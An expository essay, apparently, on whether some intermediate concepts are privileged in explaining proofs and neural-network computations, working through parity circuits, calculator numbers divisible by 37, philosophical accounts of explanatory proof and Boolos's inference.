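# Whether some intermediate concepts are essential to explaining what a neural network computes

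## The question and five ways to test an answer

A mathematical proof usually reaches its theorem through lemmas, which are smaller results proved along the way. A neural network works in a loosely similar way, turning its input into a long series of internal numbers and computing its output from those. Anyone explaining either result has to decide which intermediate steps to mention. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued over which proofs show why a theorem is true as well as that it is true, a debate traced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, face a version of the same problem.

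*Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) compares two proofs that if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². One proof multiplies out and regroups to get (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². The other uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1, and defines the norm of such a number as a² + b². The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, and the theorem follows from this in one line. The norm is an intermediate concept, meaning one that an explanation uses between its starting point and its conclusion. Avigad holds that the first proof, which doesn't use the norm, leaves the result mysterious, though it is logically complete.

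Is the norm a better concept for explaining the theorem than the alternatives, or do mathematicians simply like it? Similarly, are some of the many quantities a researcher could name inside a network better than others for explaining what the network does? An intermediate concept is privileged if it is better in this sense, but it is hard to say what would establish that it is.

### What there is to explain in a network

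A neural network is a mathematical function arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that encode the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each later layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it, applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results on. These results are the layer's activations, and each position that holds one is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, but it doesn't specify what the activations in the middle layers will stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

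A feature is a quantity that can be read from the activations. It may be the value of one neuron or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' values. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to correspond to a concept and make a causal difference to the output. Leaving the causal claim out of the definition makes that claim testable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for the thing it stands for, such as a curve in an image. The comparison with lemmas needs the first sense.

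Anyone explaining a network first has to say which behaviour they are explaining. A behaviour is a regular relationship between the network's inputs and outputs on a stated set or distribution of inputs. The choice of inputs affects the answer, because the parts of a language model that produce one reply to one prompt may not be the parts that handle a whole type of task. The required precision also affects the answer. Interpretability researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, which is a selection of the network's parts and the connections between them. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. A researcher who needs 99% will probably have to name more concepts than one who needs 70%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accordingly treat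 the required precision as part of the question that an explanation answers.

### One table, three routes

Different intermediate steps can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a function of three bits, a, b and c, might output 1 when their sum is odd and 0 when it is even. A table of the eight possible inputs and their outputs describes this behaviour completely, but at least three different computations produce it.

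The first route compares a with b and records a 1 if they differ. It then compares this value, the running parity, with c in the same way and outputs the result. The second route counts the ones. A small network can do this with three internal neurons that switch on when the count is at least one, two and three, respectively. The output is the first neuron minus the second plus the third. The third route uses four detectors, one for each input pattern whose sum is odd, and outputs 1 if any of them switches on.

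| Input (a, b, c) | Running parity of a and b | Count of ones | Detector that switches on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 001 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 010 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 3 | 111 | 1 |

These are three different hidden quantities. If the count is 1, the running parity may be 0 or 1, as the second and third rows show, so the count does not determine the running parity. Nor does the running parity determine the count. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which route a network takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the steps inside the model, so that a researcher could locate each one there. All three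 routes are behaviourally faithful to any network that computes the table, but usually at most one is explanatorily faithful to a particular network.

### The five tests

There are several things one might mean by saying that an intermediate concept is privileged, and each suggests a test:

- Necessity: does every adequate explanation contain the concept?
- Length: how much longer is the shortest explanation that does without it?
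- Use: does changing the feature inside the network change the output as the explanation predicts?
- Recurrence: does the concept reappear in independent proofs, trainings or observers?
- Reach: does the explanation built on the concept still hold for cases it was not built on?

The list is a device for ordering the cases that follow, not an established scheme from the literature, though each test has relatives there.

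Necessity is the strictest of the five tests, and most concepts fail it. The norm fails because the algebra alone proves the theorem. All three intermediates in the parity table fail because each has two rivals that produce the same outputs. Interpretability researchers also use "necessary" for a weaker property. Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour worse. Deleting the running parity from a network that takes the first route would spoil its answers. That is evidence that this network relies on the running parity, but another explanation of the table might still do without it.

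The length test relies on the fact that lemmas shorten proofs. *Lemmas* (2023), a paper on automated theorem proving, notes that a lemma does this because it is proved once and the argument need not be repeated at every use. Shortening a proof can determine whether anyone finds it at all. The paper describes a system that generated lemmas for theorem-proving programs and, with their help, solved a problem that no such program had solved for twenty years. The saving is slight with three bits, but with twenty the detector route needs 524,288 detectors, one for every odd pattern, while the running parity needs nineteen comparisons. A weakness of the test is that length depends on what counts as a single step. If "is this number odd?" counts as one step, the counting route becomes very short, so a comparison of lengths means little until the permitted steps are fixed.

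In the use test, a researcher overwrites an activation in the network. Suppose the input is 110 and the network takes the first route, so the running parity and the output are both 0. If the researcher sets the running parity to 1 and changes nothing else, the explanation predicts that the output will switch to 1. Now suppose the network instead works by counting, but has a spare neuron that happens to hold the running parity and connects to nothing further on. A researcher could read the value there, but overwriting it would have no effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier work by Harding, therefore require that an activation pattern be both readable and used before they say it represents a property. They also require that transplanting the pattern into an input that lacks the property predictably makes the model process that input as if it had the property.

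Proofs have no activations to overwrite, but one can imagine changing the objects in them. D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, describes a proposal by Frans and Weber to find out what a theorem depends on in this way. He connects it with Proclus's fifth-century objection to Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Euclid extends one side and uses the exterior angle this creates. Proclus objected that the angles have that sum even if nobody extends the side. The sum stays the same when the exterior angle varies, so on this view the exterior angle helps to establish the theorem without being the reason for it. The method suits geometry, where it is easy to imagine moving the parts of a figure, but D'Alessandro thinks it remains to be seen how well it works elsewhere.

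The recurrence test looks at many proofs or networks instead of one. If researchers train many networks separately on the same task and the same feature keeps turning up, the task itself may favour it. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They find decent support for the weak claim but much less for the strong one, and recent work has found the similarity measurements for the strong claim fragile. The parity table suggests one reason for caution. Nothing in it favours comparing a with b first over comparing b with c first, so two networks could both take the first route and still hold different intermediate values. A feature may also recur because the networks were trained in similar ways, rather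 than because of the task.

Reach concerns new cases. Suppose someone has studied a network only on the four inputs where c is 0. "The output is 1 when exactly one bit is 1" fits those rows, and so does "the output is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1", but the two rules give different outputs for 111. In the philosophy of mathematics, Mark Steiner required something similar, that an explanatory proof should yield proofs of neighbouring theorems if we vary the property it depends on. D'Alessandro reports Marc Lange's objection that we can see whether a proof explains its theorem without asking what else it might prove. That seems fair for proofs, but it has less force for networks, because people often want an explanation so that they can predict what a network will do on untried inputs.

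The tests can give different answers. If a network works by the four detectors, the use test favours the detectors, because the output depends on them. The length and reach tests favour the count or the running parity, which give a shorter description and carry over to longer inputs. The use test is more useful to someone who wants to repair this particular network, while length and reach are more useful to someone who wants to know what parity is.

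### Essential to the computation, helpful to the reader

None of the five tests measures whether a person finds the concept illuminating. That is a separate claim, but it is easy to confuse with the others because the explanations people remember tend to be illuminating. Mazur (2017), in *On the word “because” in mathematics, and elsewhere*, describes an explanation as a satisfactory answer to a "why" question and immediately asks, "Satisfactory, then, to whom?" Mazur doubts that any explanation of a theorem is the only good one. Some philosophers go further and make the reader part of the definition. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos hold that a proof explains when it produces understanding, so the same proof may explain a theorem to an expert but not to a beginner. D’Alessandro discusses this view with some sympathy.

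Definitions show how much the two claims can differ. *What Mathematical Logic Says about the Foundations of Mathematics* (2016) argues that a definition is only an abbreviation, which one could always replace with the longer expression, and also that definitions are indispensable to anyone who studies mathematics. These statements are compatible because the first is about logic and the second is about people. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) makes a similar distinction between a derivation and the author's choice of which intermediate statements to present as lemmas. Two papers can contain the same derivation but divide it into different lemmas, which gives their readers different results to reuse.

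With networks, the confusion can do harm in two ways. A tidy story in familiar terms may not match anything the network does. Barez and colleagues warn that current research practice rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones, so they score causal validity and human interpretability separately. A network may also depend on a quantity for which people have no word. Researchers disagree about whether there is a single correct account of a network's own steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is, but allow that the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's concepts and purposes. Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect a unique division into parts, and would judge each proposed division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

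The answer matters for two problems in AI safety. An ontology is the set of objects and properties that a person or a model uses to represent the world. Ontology identification is the task of finding what in a model's ontology corresponds to a given human concept. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the task of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where people cannot check, as in a thought experiment about whether a diamond is still in its vault. Both tasks assume that the model contains the wanted concept. If some concepts are privileged, there is reason to expect a capable model to contain them. If none are, a model might perform perfectly and still lack the concept people care about. For example, a researcher might want to read from the counting network's three internal neurons whether a and b differ. This is impossible because the inputs 001 and 010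 produce identical activations in those neurons, but a and b differ in only one of the two inputs.

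## Why every calculator number is divisible by 37: what makes a proof explanatory

On a calculator keypad the digits 1 to 9 form a square, with 1, 2 and 3 in the bottom row and 7, 8 and 9 in the top row. A calculator number is made by typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal and then typing them again in reverse order. The bottom row gives 123321, and the left column, read upwards, gives 147741. Each of the eight lines can be typed in two directions, so there are sixteen calculator numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37. A 1986 note in the *Mathematical Gazette* raised the question of whether this was a coincidence, and a later article in the same journal concluded that it was not. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, uses the example to ask why some valid proofs explain a theorem while others only establish it.

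### Three proofs of one theorem

The most direct proof is to do the sixteen divisions.

| Line | Number | Divided by 37 | Line reversed | Divided by 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row | 123321 | 3333 | 321123 | 8679 |
| Middle row | 456654 | 12342 | 654456 | 17688 |
| Top row | 789987 | 21351 | 987789 | 26697 |
| Left column | 147741 | 3993 | 741147 | 20031 |
| Middle column | 258852 | 6996 | 852258 | 23034 |
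| Right column | 369963 | 9999 | 963369 | 26037 |
| Diagonal from 1 to 9 | 159951 | 4323 | 951159 | 25707 |
| Diagonal from 3 to 7 | 357753 | 9669 | 753357 | 20361 |

Dividing by 37 never leaves a remainder, so the theorem is true. But someone who has worked through the whole table still doesn't know why every number in it is divisible by 37.

The *Gazette*'s later article gave a different proof, which starts from the layout of the keys. Along any line the digits rise or fall by equal steps, so they form an arithmetic progression a, a + d, a + 2d. For the line 7, 4, 1, a is 7 and d is −3. The calculator number is therefore

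100000a + 10000(a + d) + 1000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a.

Collecting terms gives 111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d). Since 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37, every calculator number is a multiple of 37, which completes the progression proof.

Another proof, the midpoint proof, does not mention the step d. Let the digits be x, y and z, and assume only that the middle digit is the average of the other two, so x + z = 2y. Let F be the three-digit number 100x + 10y + z and let R be its reverse, 100z + 10y + x. The calculator number is 1000F + R, or 999F + (F + R). The sum F + R is 101(x + z) + 20y, which is 202y + 20y, or 222y. For example, 741 + 147 = 888 = 222 × 4. Since 999 = 27 × 37 and 222 = 6 × 37, the calculator number is divisible by 37.

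Do the progression proof and the midpoint proof use the same intermediate concept? They pick out the same triples of digits, because x + z = 2y holds exactly when x, y and z are evenly spaced. But they pass through different quantities, and the midpoint proof extends more easily. Suppose x, y and z are any three digits, and call x + z − 2y their imbalance. The same algebra then gives

calculator number = 999F + 222y + 101 × imbalance.

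Since 37 divides 999 and 222 but not 101, it divides the whole number exactly when it divides the imbalance. With single digits the imbalance lies between −18 and 18, so 37 divides it only when it is 0. Even spacing is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, but the progression proof as it stands doesn't show that it is necessary. The keypad is incidental. Using the digits 1 to 9, there are 32 evenly spaced triples with unequal digits, and the keypad's lines give only half of them. The triple 1, 3, 5 is not a line on the keypad, but 135531 is 37 × 3663.

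Even spacing still fails the necessity test from the previous section, because dividing each of the sixteen numbers by 37 proves the theorem without it. If even spacing is privileged, there must be another reason, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Varying the property

In 1978, Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof must make evident that its result depends on a characterizing property, which distinguishes one object or structure from others in the same family. Varying that property should yield neighbouring theorems. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, describe Steiner's example, a proof that √2 is not a fraction. If √2 were a/b, then a² would equal 2b². But the prime 2 appears an even number of times in the factorization of any square, so it appears an even number of times in a² and an odd number of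 times in 2b². The same argument works for √3 and √5, but not for √4, which equals the fraction 2/1.

The midpoint proof does well by this standard. The family is all triples of digits, and the characterizing property is an imbalance of 0. If the imbalance is 1 instead, the proof yields a new theorem that every such number, for example 124421, leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 37. Changing the base in which the digits are written yields another theorem. Both 999 and 222 are multiples of 111, which is 10² + 10 + 1, and 37 matters only because it divides 111. In base eight the corresponding number is 8² + 8 + 1 = 73, and 73 divides every number built in this way from evenly spaced digits. The sixteen divisions have no comparable part to vary, so someone who wanted the base-eight theorem would have to start again without knowing which divisor to try.

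Some proofs that seem explanatory cannot be varied like this. Lange gives the example of an isosceles trapezoid, in which two lines drawn across the figure are equal because each is the mirror image of the other. If the trapezoid isn't isosceles, there is no mirror symmetry and the argument yields no new theorem. Michael Resnik and David Kushner made a similar point about the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another must be zero somewhere in between. The standard proof fails if one replaces the real numbers with the fractions. Hafner and Mancosu (2005), in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, added a counterexample from real analysis, a proof that mathematicians regard as explanatory but that does not fit Steiner's definition. Citing William James's warning against starting a study of religion with a definition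 of its essence, they recommend collecting varied examples before building a theory.

Erik Weber and Liza Verhoeven have tried to repair Steiner's account by comparing pairs of proofs to explain why one class of objects has a property while another class has a different one. This suits the calculator numbers, where an imbalance of 0 gives one remainder and an imbalance of 1 gives another. It doesn't help with the trapezoid, because there is no second theorem to compare.

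### Doing more with fewer patterns

Philip Kitcher's account starts from a whole body of knowledge instead of a single proof. There are many ways to derive some accepted statements from others. The best way derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument, and those patterns must be strict enough that they can't be used to derive just anything. A derivation explains if it follows one of these patterns.

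The midpoint proof does resemble a rule that many people learn at school, which is to test whether a number is divisible by 9 by adding up its digits. That test works because 10 is 9 + 1, so replacing each 10 with 1 changes a number only by a multiple of 9. The midpoint proof replaces 1000 with 999 + 1 for the same reason.

But long division is also a single strict pattern, and it can settle whether any given number divides another. Lange raises this objection about brute-force proofs in general. A geometer can prove many theorems by turning the figure into coordinates and working through the algebra, so Kitcher's best collection will probably include that method, but such proofs often explain very little. A defender of Kitcher could answer that long division, unlike the digit-sum argument, never establishes a general rule about infinitely many numbers, but the theorem about calculator numbers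 concerns only sixteen numbers.

Mathematical practice provides evidence on both sides. In a 1979 book on algebraic geometry, Gregory Brumfiel refused to prove results for the real numbers and then transfer them to similar number systems. Brumfiel wrote that such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hafner and Mancosu later applied Kitcher's account to three methods of proving theorems in this area, including the one Brumfiel rejected, and found that the results contradicted mathematicians' judgments. Joachim Frans has since defended the more modest claim that proofs can contribute to understanding by unifying, with examples that include Pythagoras' theorem. This claim is easier to accept but, unlike Kitcher's account, gives us no way to decide which proofs are explanatory.

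### Matching what is striking about the result

In Lange's own account, we ask why a theorem holds because something about the result strikes us, such as its symmetry, its simplicity or the fact that it covers many cases at once. A proof explains the result if it derives that feature from a similar feature of the set-up. The striking feature of the calculator numbers is that 37 divides every one of them. Dividing each of the sixteen numbers by 37 treats them separately, so their shared divisibility looks like luck. The progression proof starts from something that all sixteen have in common because of how we build them.

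This account implies that some true statements have no explanation. The decimal expansion of *e* begins 2.718281828, with 1828 appearing twice in a row. Mathematicians regard the repetition as a coincidence. They can derive these digits in many ways, but no known derivation starts from anything that resembles a repetition. For other results, asking for an explanation makes no sense. Lange's example is that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4. Nothing about this is striking, so Lange thinks that any correct proof is as good an answer as any other to why it is true.

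Symmetry provides Lange's clearest examples. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i² = −1, and its conjugate is a − bi. In 1746 d'Alembert proved that if a complex number solves a polynomial equation with real coefficients, then so does its conjugate. For example, the solutions of z³ + 6z − 20 = 0 are 2, −1 + 3i and −1 − 3i. One proof, which Lange regards as brute force, is by calculation. The conjugate of a sum is the sum of the conjugates, and the same is true of products, so conjugating z conjugates the value of the polynomial. If that value is 0 for z, it is also 0 for the conjugate of z. The proof Lange prefers uses the fact that i and −i are interchangeable under the rules of complex arithmetic, which specify only that each squares to −1. Swapping them therefore keeps true statements true. If the coefficients are real, the swap also leaves the equation unchanged, so it turns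 each solution into its conjugate, which must be a solution too. This can fail when the coefficients aren't all real. For example, i solves z − i = 0, but −i doesn't.

Otávio Bueno and Melisa Vivanco question whether the feature Lange identifies here is a symmetry. The two proofs may also be more alike than Lange suggests. Checking that swapping i and −i preserves sums and products would take the same calculations that appear in the brute-force proof. Both proofs use the same intermediate fact, but the second presents it as the reason for the result.

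Resnik and Kushner doubt that any proof is explanatory in itself. They hold that calling a proof explanatory means only that it is the kind of proof a particular audience wants. Lange replies that people can want a proof without wanting an explanation. Someone might ask for the sixteen divisions, see them, and still wonder why all sixteen numbers are divisible by 37.

Lange concedes, however, that a feature can become striking because of a proof one has just read. A common way to add up the numbers from 1 to n is to pair the first with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. When n is odd, a middle number is left over, so this case needs separate treatment. A reader begins to wonder why the two cases agree only after seeing that both give n(n + 1)/2. Writing the sum forwards and backwards and adding the two lines covers both cases at once. Lange also accepts that extraterrestrials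 who found different features striking ought to regard different proofs as explanatory.

The calculator numbers show that this matters even among humans. Suppose someone is struck that 37 divides both 123321 and 321123, so that reversing the line makes no difference. Reversing a line changes the sign of d and replaces a with a + 2d, but it leaves the middle digit and the imbalance unchanged. The midpoint proof is then the better explanation by Lange's standard. Someone who is struck only that all sixteen numbers are divisible by 37 has no such reason to prefer it.

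Another objection concerns Lange's focus on proofs. Lange allows that a theorem can explain its own instances, but only if it has a proof that treats those instances alike. D'Alessandro, in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, replies that mathematicians often name a fact as the explanation without considering how to prove it. One textbook states, without proof, that a whole number is a sum of two squares exactly when every prime factor that is 3 more than a multiple of 4 appears an even number of times. It then says that this explains why 12 is not such a sum, since 3 appears only once in 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Mathematicians even discuss what unproved statements would explain. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and the only proof known in 2016 needed a computer. That year, Paul Seymour looked for the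 "real" reason for the theorem in Hadwiger's conjecture, a generalization that nobody then knew how to prove. Lange could say that Seymour was betting that the conjecture has a suitable proof. D'Alessandro doubts that anyone would change their mind about what explains the theorem if the eventual proof did not treat the conjecture's instances alike.

### The dispute over induction

Proof by induction is a hard case for both Steiner and Lange. For example, to prove by induction that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive natural numbers, we check that it divides 1 × 2 × 3, then show that if it divides one such product, it also divides the next. The product n(n + 1)(n + 2) exceeds the previous one, (n − 1)n(n + 1), by 3n(n + 1), and 6 divides this difference because either n or n + 1 is even. A more direct proof uses the fact that among any three consecutive numbers, at least one is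 even and exactly one is a multiple of 3.

Lange holds that the inductive proof has some explanatory value but does not fully explain the theorem, because it singles out the triple 1, 2, 3. Steiner also thought that inductive proofs usually fail to explain, because one cannot vary them. But Lange points out that this one is easy to adapt to show that the product of four consecutive numbers is divisible by 24, so it seems to be explanatory by Steiner's own criterion.

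Lange had earlier given a more general argument against the explanatory value of induction. An induction can start at 5 instead of 1 and work both upwards and downwards. If ordinary induction explains, this version presumably does too. The theorem's truth for 1 would then help explain its truth for 5, and vice versa, which is circular. Alan Baker denies that the two kinds of induction are equally explanatory. Miguel Hoeltje, Benjamin Schnieder and Alex Steinberg think the argument assumes that a general statement explains its instances, and they reject that assumption. John Baldwin and Ellen Lehet go further and defend the explanatory value of induction. These philosophers agree about what the proofs establish and how they work, so more mathematics is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

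### What would have happened otherwise

Outside mathematics, a popular idea is that an explanation tells us how things would have gone if something had been different. Several philosophers have extended this idea to proofs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a fact F explains a fact G if one conditional is true and its reverse is false:

- If F had not been the case, G would not have been the case. (This must be true.)
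- If G had not been the case, F would not have been the case. (This must be false.)

Requiring the reverse to be false prevents two facts from explaining each other.

Every line on the keypad is evenly spaced, and 37 divides every calculator number. If the 5 and the 6 changed places, the middle row would become 4, 6, 5, and 465564 leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 37. The divisibility therefore fails without the even spacing, as the account requires. But the reverse also seems to hold. If 37 had failed to divide one of the numbers, then by the midpoint proof some line would not have been evenly spaced. If so, the account wrongly implies that even spacing does not explain the divisibility.

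One solution is to use the structural equations that statisticians use to model causes. In such a model, the value of F is set from outside and the value of G depends on F. Changing G directly has no effect on F, so the reverse conditional is false. This gives the right answer, but only because the person building the model has already decided which fact depends on which. Victor Gijsbers, who defends a theory of this kind, accepts that the direction of explanation comes from mathematical practice rather than from the mathematics itself.

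A calculator's keys could be rearranged, but 37 could not fail to divide 1221. On the standard theory of conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so every conditional that begins "if 37 did not divide 1221" is true. Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley try to avoid this result by allowing impossible worlds, in which some mathematical truths are false. Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that one can meaningfully vary mathematical facts in this way. Lange objects that too many of these conditionals come out true, and that a proof's ability to answer what-if questions is a poor guide to whether it explains.

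### Whether mathematicians agree

Most of these arguments rely on claims about what mathematicians find explanatory, usually supported by only a few quotations. Mejía Ramos and colleagues tested such judgements experimentally. They took nine proofs from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*, all showing that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. They showed the proofs in random pairs to 38 research mathematicians, 16 at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University. Each mathematician made 20 comparisons, 760 in total. The researchers asked them to choose the argument that best explains why the proposition holds, without considering how a particular audience might receive it.

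The researchers then gave each proof a score on a common scale. If two proofs have scores s and t, the estimated chance that a mathematician prefers the first is eˢ/(eˢ + eᵗ), so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

| Proof | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Factorizes the equation, in continuous prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorization | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
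| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the equation fails for any other x | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Factorizes as in the elementary proof, in more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Expands the function as a series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Finds approximate solutions by computer | −2.70 |

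The mathematicians agreed closely. When the researchers repeatedly split them into two random halves and scored the proofs separately for each half, the scores had an average correlation of 0.947. The proof by contradiction did far better than the picture, although philosophers have often described proofs by contradiction as unexplanatory and pictures as explanatory. With only one example of each kind, this result is a counterexample to those generalizations but doesn't show that the opposite is generally true.

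It is less clear what the mathematicians were agreeing about. The elementary and two-column proofs contain the same argument, but their scores imply that a mathematician would prefer the elementary version about 85% of the time. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that experts found the extra detail in the two-column version a hindrance. If so, the participants were partly judging how easy the proofs were to follow, despite the instructions. The proposition looks no more striking than Lange's integral, so Lange's account suggests that no proof of it explains more than another. Mejía Ramos and colleagues think their participants' consistent rankings challenge that prediction, but Lange could reply that the participants were ranking the proofs by clarity.

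Earlier surveys had found less agreement. In one described by Mejía Ramos and colleagues, 112 mathematicians rated a single proof against 20 adjectives and did not agree closely. However, "explanatory" was not among the adjectives, and people tend to be more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one.

Steiner thought mathematicians routinely bring up explanation unprompted, while Resnik and Kushner thought they rarely do. D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro search 5,000 mathematics preprints for passages about why a result is true. Many of the initial results were weak, so D'Alessandro had the model filter them, leaving about 1,250 passages from about 735 papers. D'Alessandro estimates that a fifth of these passages are unambiguous, a fifth are poor and the rest are borderline. If the same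 proportions hold for papers, about 150 of the 5,000 (3%) clearly appeal to explanation, or about 590 (12%) including borderline cases.

These figures are rough. The filtering prompt included an instruction to discard at least 50 to 60% of the examples, which partly determined the total. The search prompt also included a long survey of philosophical theories of explanation, which may have made the model more likely to pick passages that fit them. Many of the passages are still informative. One author rejects an earlier proof as "too magical", and another warns that a shortcut will make the results seem "somewhat miraculous". Both complaints resemble the dissatisfaction that the sixteen divisions produce.

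### From proofs to features

Suppose researchers train a network to take a triple of digits from 0 to 9 and output the remainder when its calculator number is divided by 37. The remainder depends only on the imbalance, and each of the 37 possible imbalances gives a different remainder. The researchers find a direction in activation space that tracks the imbalance, and want to know whether the explanation should include it.

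Steiner's criterion would require the output to change systematically as the feature varies. If the researcher changes the feature from its value for an imbalance of 0 to its value for an imbalance of 1, the output should change from 0 to 27. Someone has to choose the family of inputs, but after that the result does not depend on the observer. Steiner also requires the dependence to be evident from the proof, which presupposes a reader, but an experiment on a network does not need that condition.

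Kitcher's criterion would require the same feature to help explain many behaviours. For example, it would count in the imbalance's favour if the network also used the imbalance to judge whether digits are evenly spaced. Applying the criterion requires a list of behaviours and a way to count patterns of explanation, and people could reasonably disagree about both. But once they have settled these, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation illuminating.

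The counterfactual criterion works better for networks than for proofs, because a researcher can overwrite an activation instead of having to imagine impossible arithmetic. The direction of dependence is also a fact about the network, since changing the output of an ordinary layered network doesn't change the earlier activations. However, the criterion is too easy to satisfy. In a network with 1,000 separate detectors, one for each triple, every detector would satisfy it. The resulting explanation would be true of that network but as unhelpful as the sixteen divisions.

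Lange's criterion depends on an audience, because some feature of the behaviour has to stand out to someone. A researcher who noticed that reversing the digits never changes the output would look for a feature that reversal also leaves unchanged. The imbalance is such a feature, but the step from the first digit to the second is not. We could remove the audience by listing every symmetry of the behaviour and looking for features that share them, but we would lose the part of Lange's account that selects which symmetry the explanation should address.

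On accounts that tie explanation to understanding, like Inglis and Mejía-Ramos's, whether something is explanatory depends on its audience. It therefore matters how a feature is described, as well as which feature it is. The 38 mathematicians gave very different scores to the same argument in two layouts, and researchers might do the same with two descriptions of the same feature.

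## Boolos's inference: a lemma that can be removed only at an impossible cost

Even spacing makes the calculator theorem easier to prove, but anyone can do without it by dividing sixteen numbers by 37. In 1987 the logician George Boolos published an argument in which doing without the helpful concept costs more than anyone could pay. It concerns a property D and a function f of two numbers. If s(x) is the successor of x, meaning x + 1, the premises are:

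- f(n, 1) = s(1), for every n.
- f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))), for every x.
- f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)), for every n and x.
- 1 has D.
- If x has D, then so does s(x), for every x.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D, where 5 is short for s(s(s(s(1)))).

The equations look harmless, but the values of f grow extremely quickly.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
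| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 2s |

A stack of 2s is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on. A stack of four 2s is 65,536. The number f(5, 5) is far larger than anything in the table.

It still seems obvious that f(5, 5) has D. The number 1 has D, so 2 has it, so 3 has it, and so on through all the positive whole numbers, including f(5, 5). But first-order logic, the standard formal logic of mathematics, cannot fully capture this "and so on". It can express claims about all objects but not about all sets or properties of objects, so it cannot define the positive whole numbers as exactly the objects reachable from 1 by taking successors.

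### The long proof and the short one

For small numbers, first-order logic is enough. To show that f(2, 2) has D, we use the equations to get f(2, 2) = f(1, f(2, 1)) = f(1, 2) = s(s(f(1, 1))) = 4. We then go from 1 to 4 in three steps, each using the premise that if a number has D, so does its successor. The same method works for f(5, 5), but going from 1 to f(5, 5) takes f(5, 5) − 1 steps.

A cleverer first-order proof would still be too long. Boolos proved that every derivation in a standard textbook system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, as Ketland (2025) recounts in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*. That number is the exponential stack of 65,536 2s, which is more symbols than any physical device could write down.

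The short proof uses second-order logic, which also allows claims about all sets. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and the successor of each of its members. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set. The proof then runs as follows:

1. N is itself inductive. Every inductive set contains 1, and if every inductive set contains x, then every inductive set contains s(x).
2. Every inductive set contains all of N, by the definition of N.
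3. If y is in N, so is f(1, y). To see this, consider the set of all y for which f(1, y) is in N. It contains 1, because f(1, 1) = s(1). If it contains y, it also contains s(y), because f(1, s(y)) is just two successors above f(1, y). The set is therefore inductive and contains all of N.
4. Suppose that f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. Then f(s(x), y) is in N for every y in N too. Consider the set of all y for which f(s(x), y) is in N. It contains 1, because f(s(x), 1) = s(1). If it contains y, then f(s(x), y) is in N, so by our supposition f(x, f(s(x), y)) is in N as well. But that is f(s(x), s(y)), so the set also contains s(y). It is inductive and contains all of N.
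5. Steps 3 and 4 show that the set of all x for which f(x, y) is in N whenever y is in N is inductive. It therefore contains all of N, including 5, so f(5, 5) is in N. The last two premises make the set of objects with D inductive, so f(5, 5) has D.

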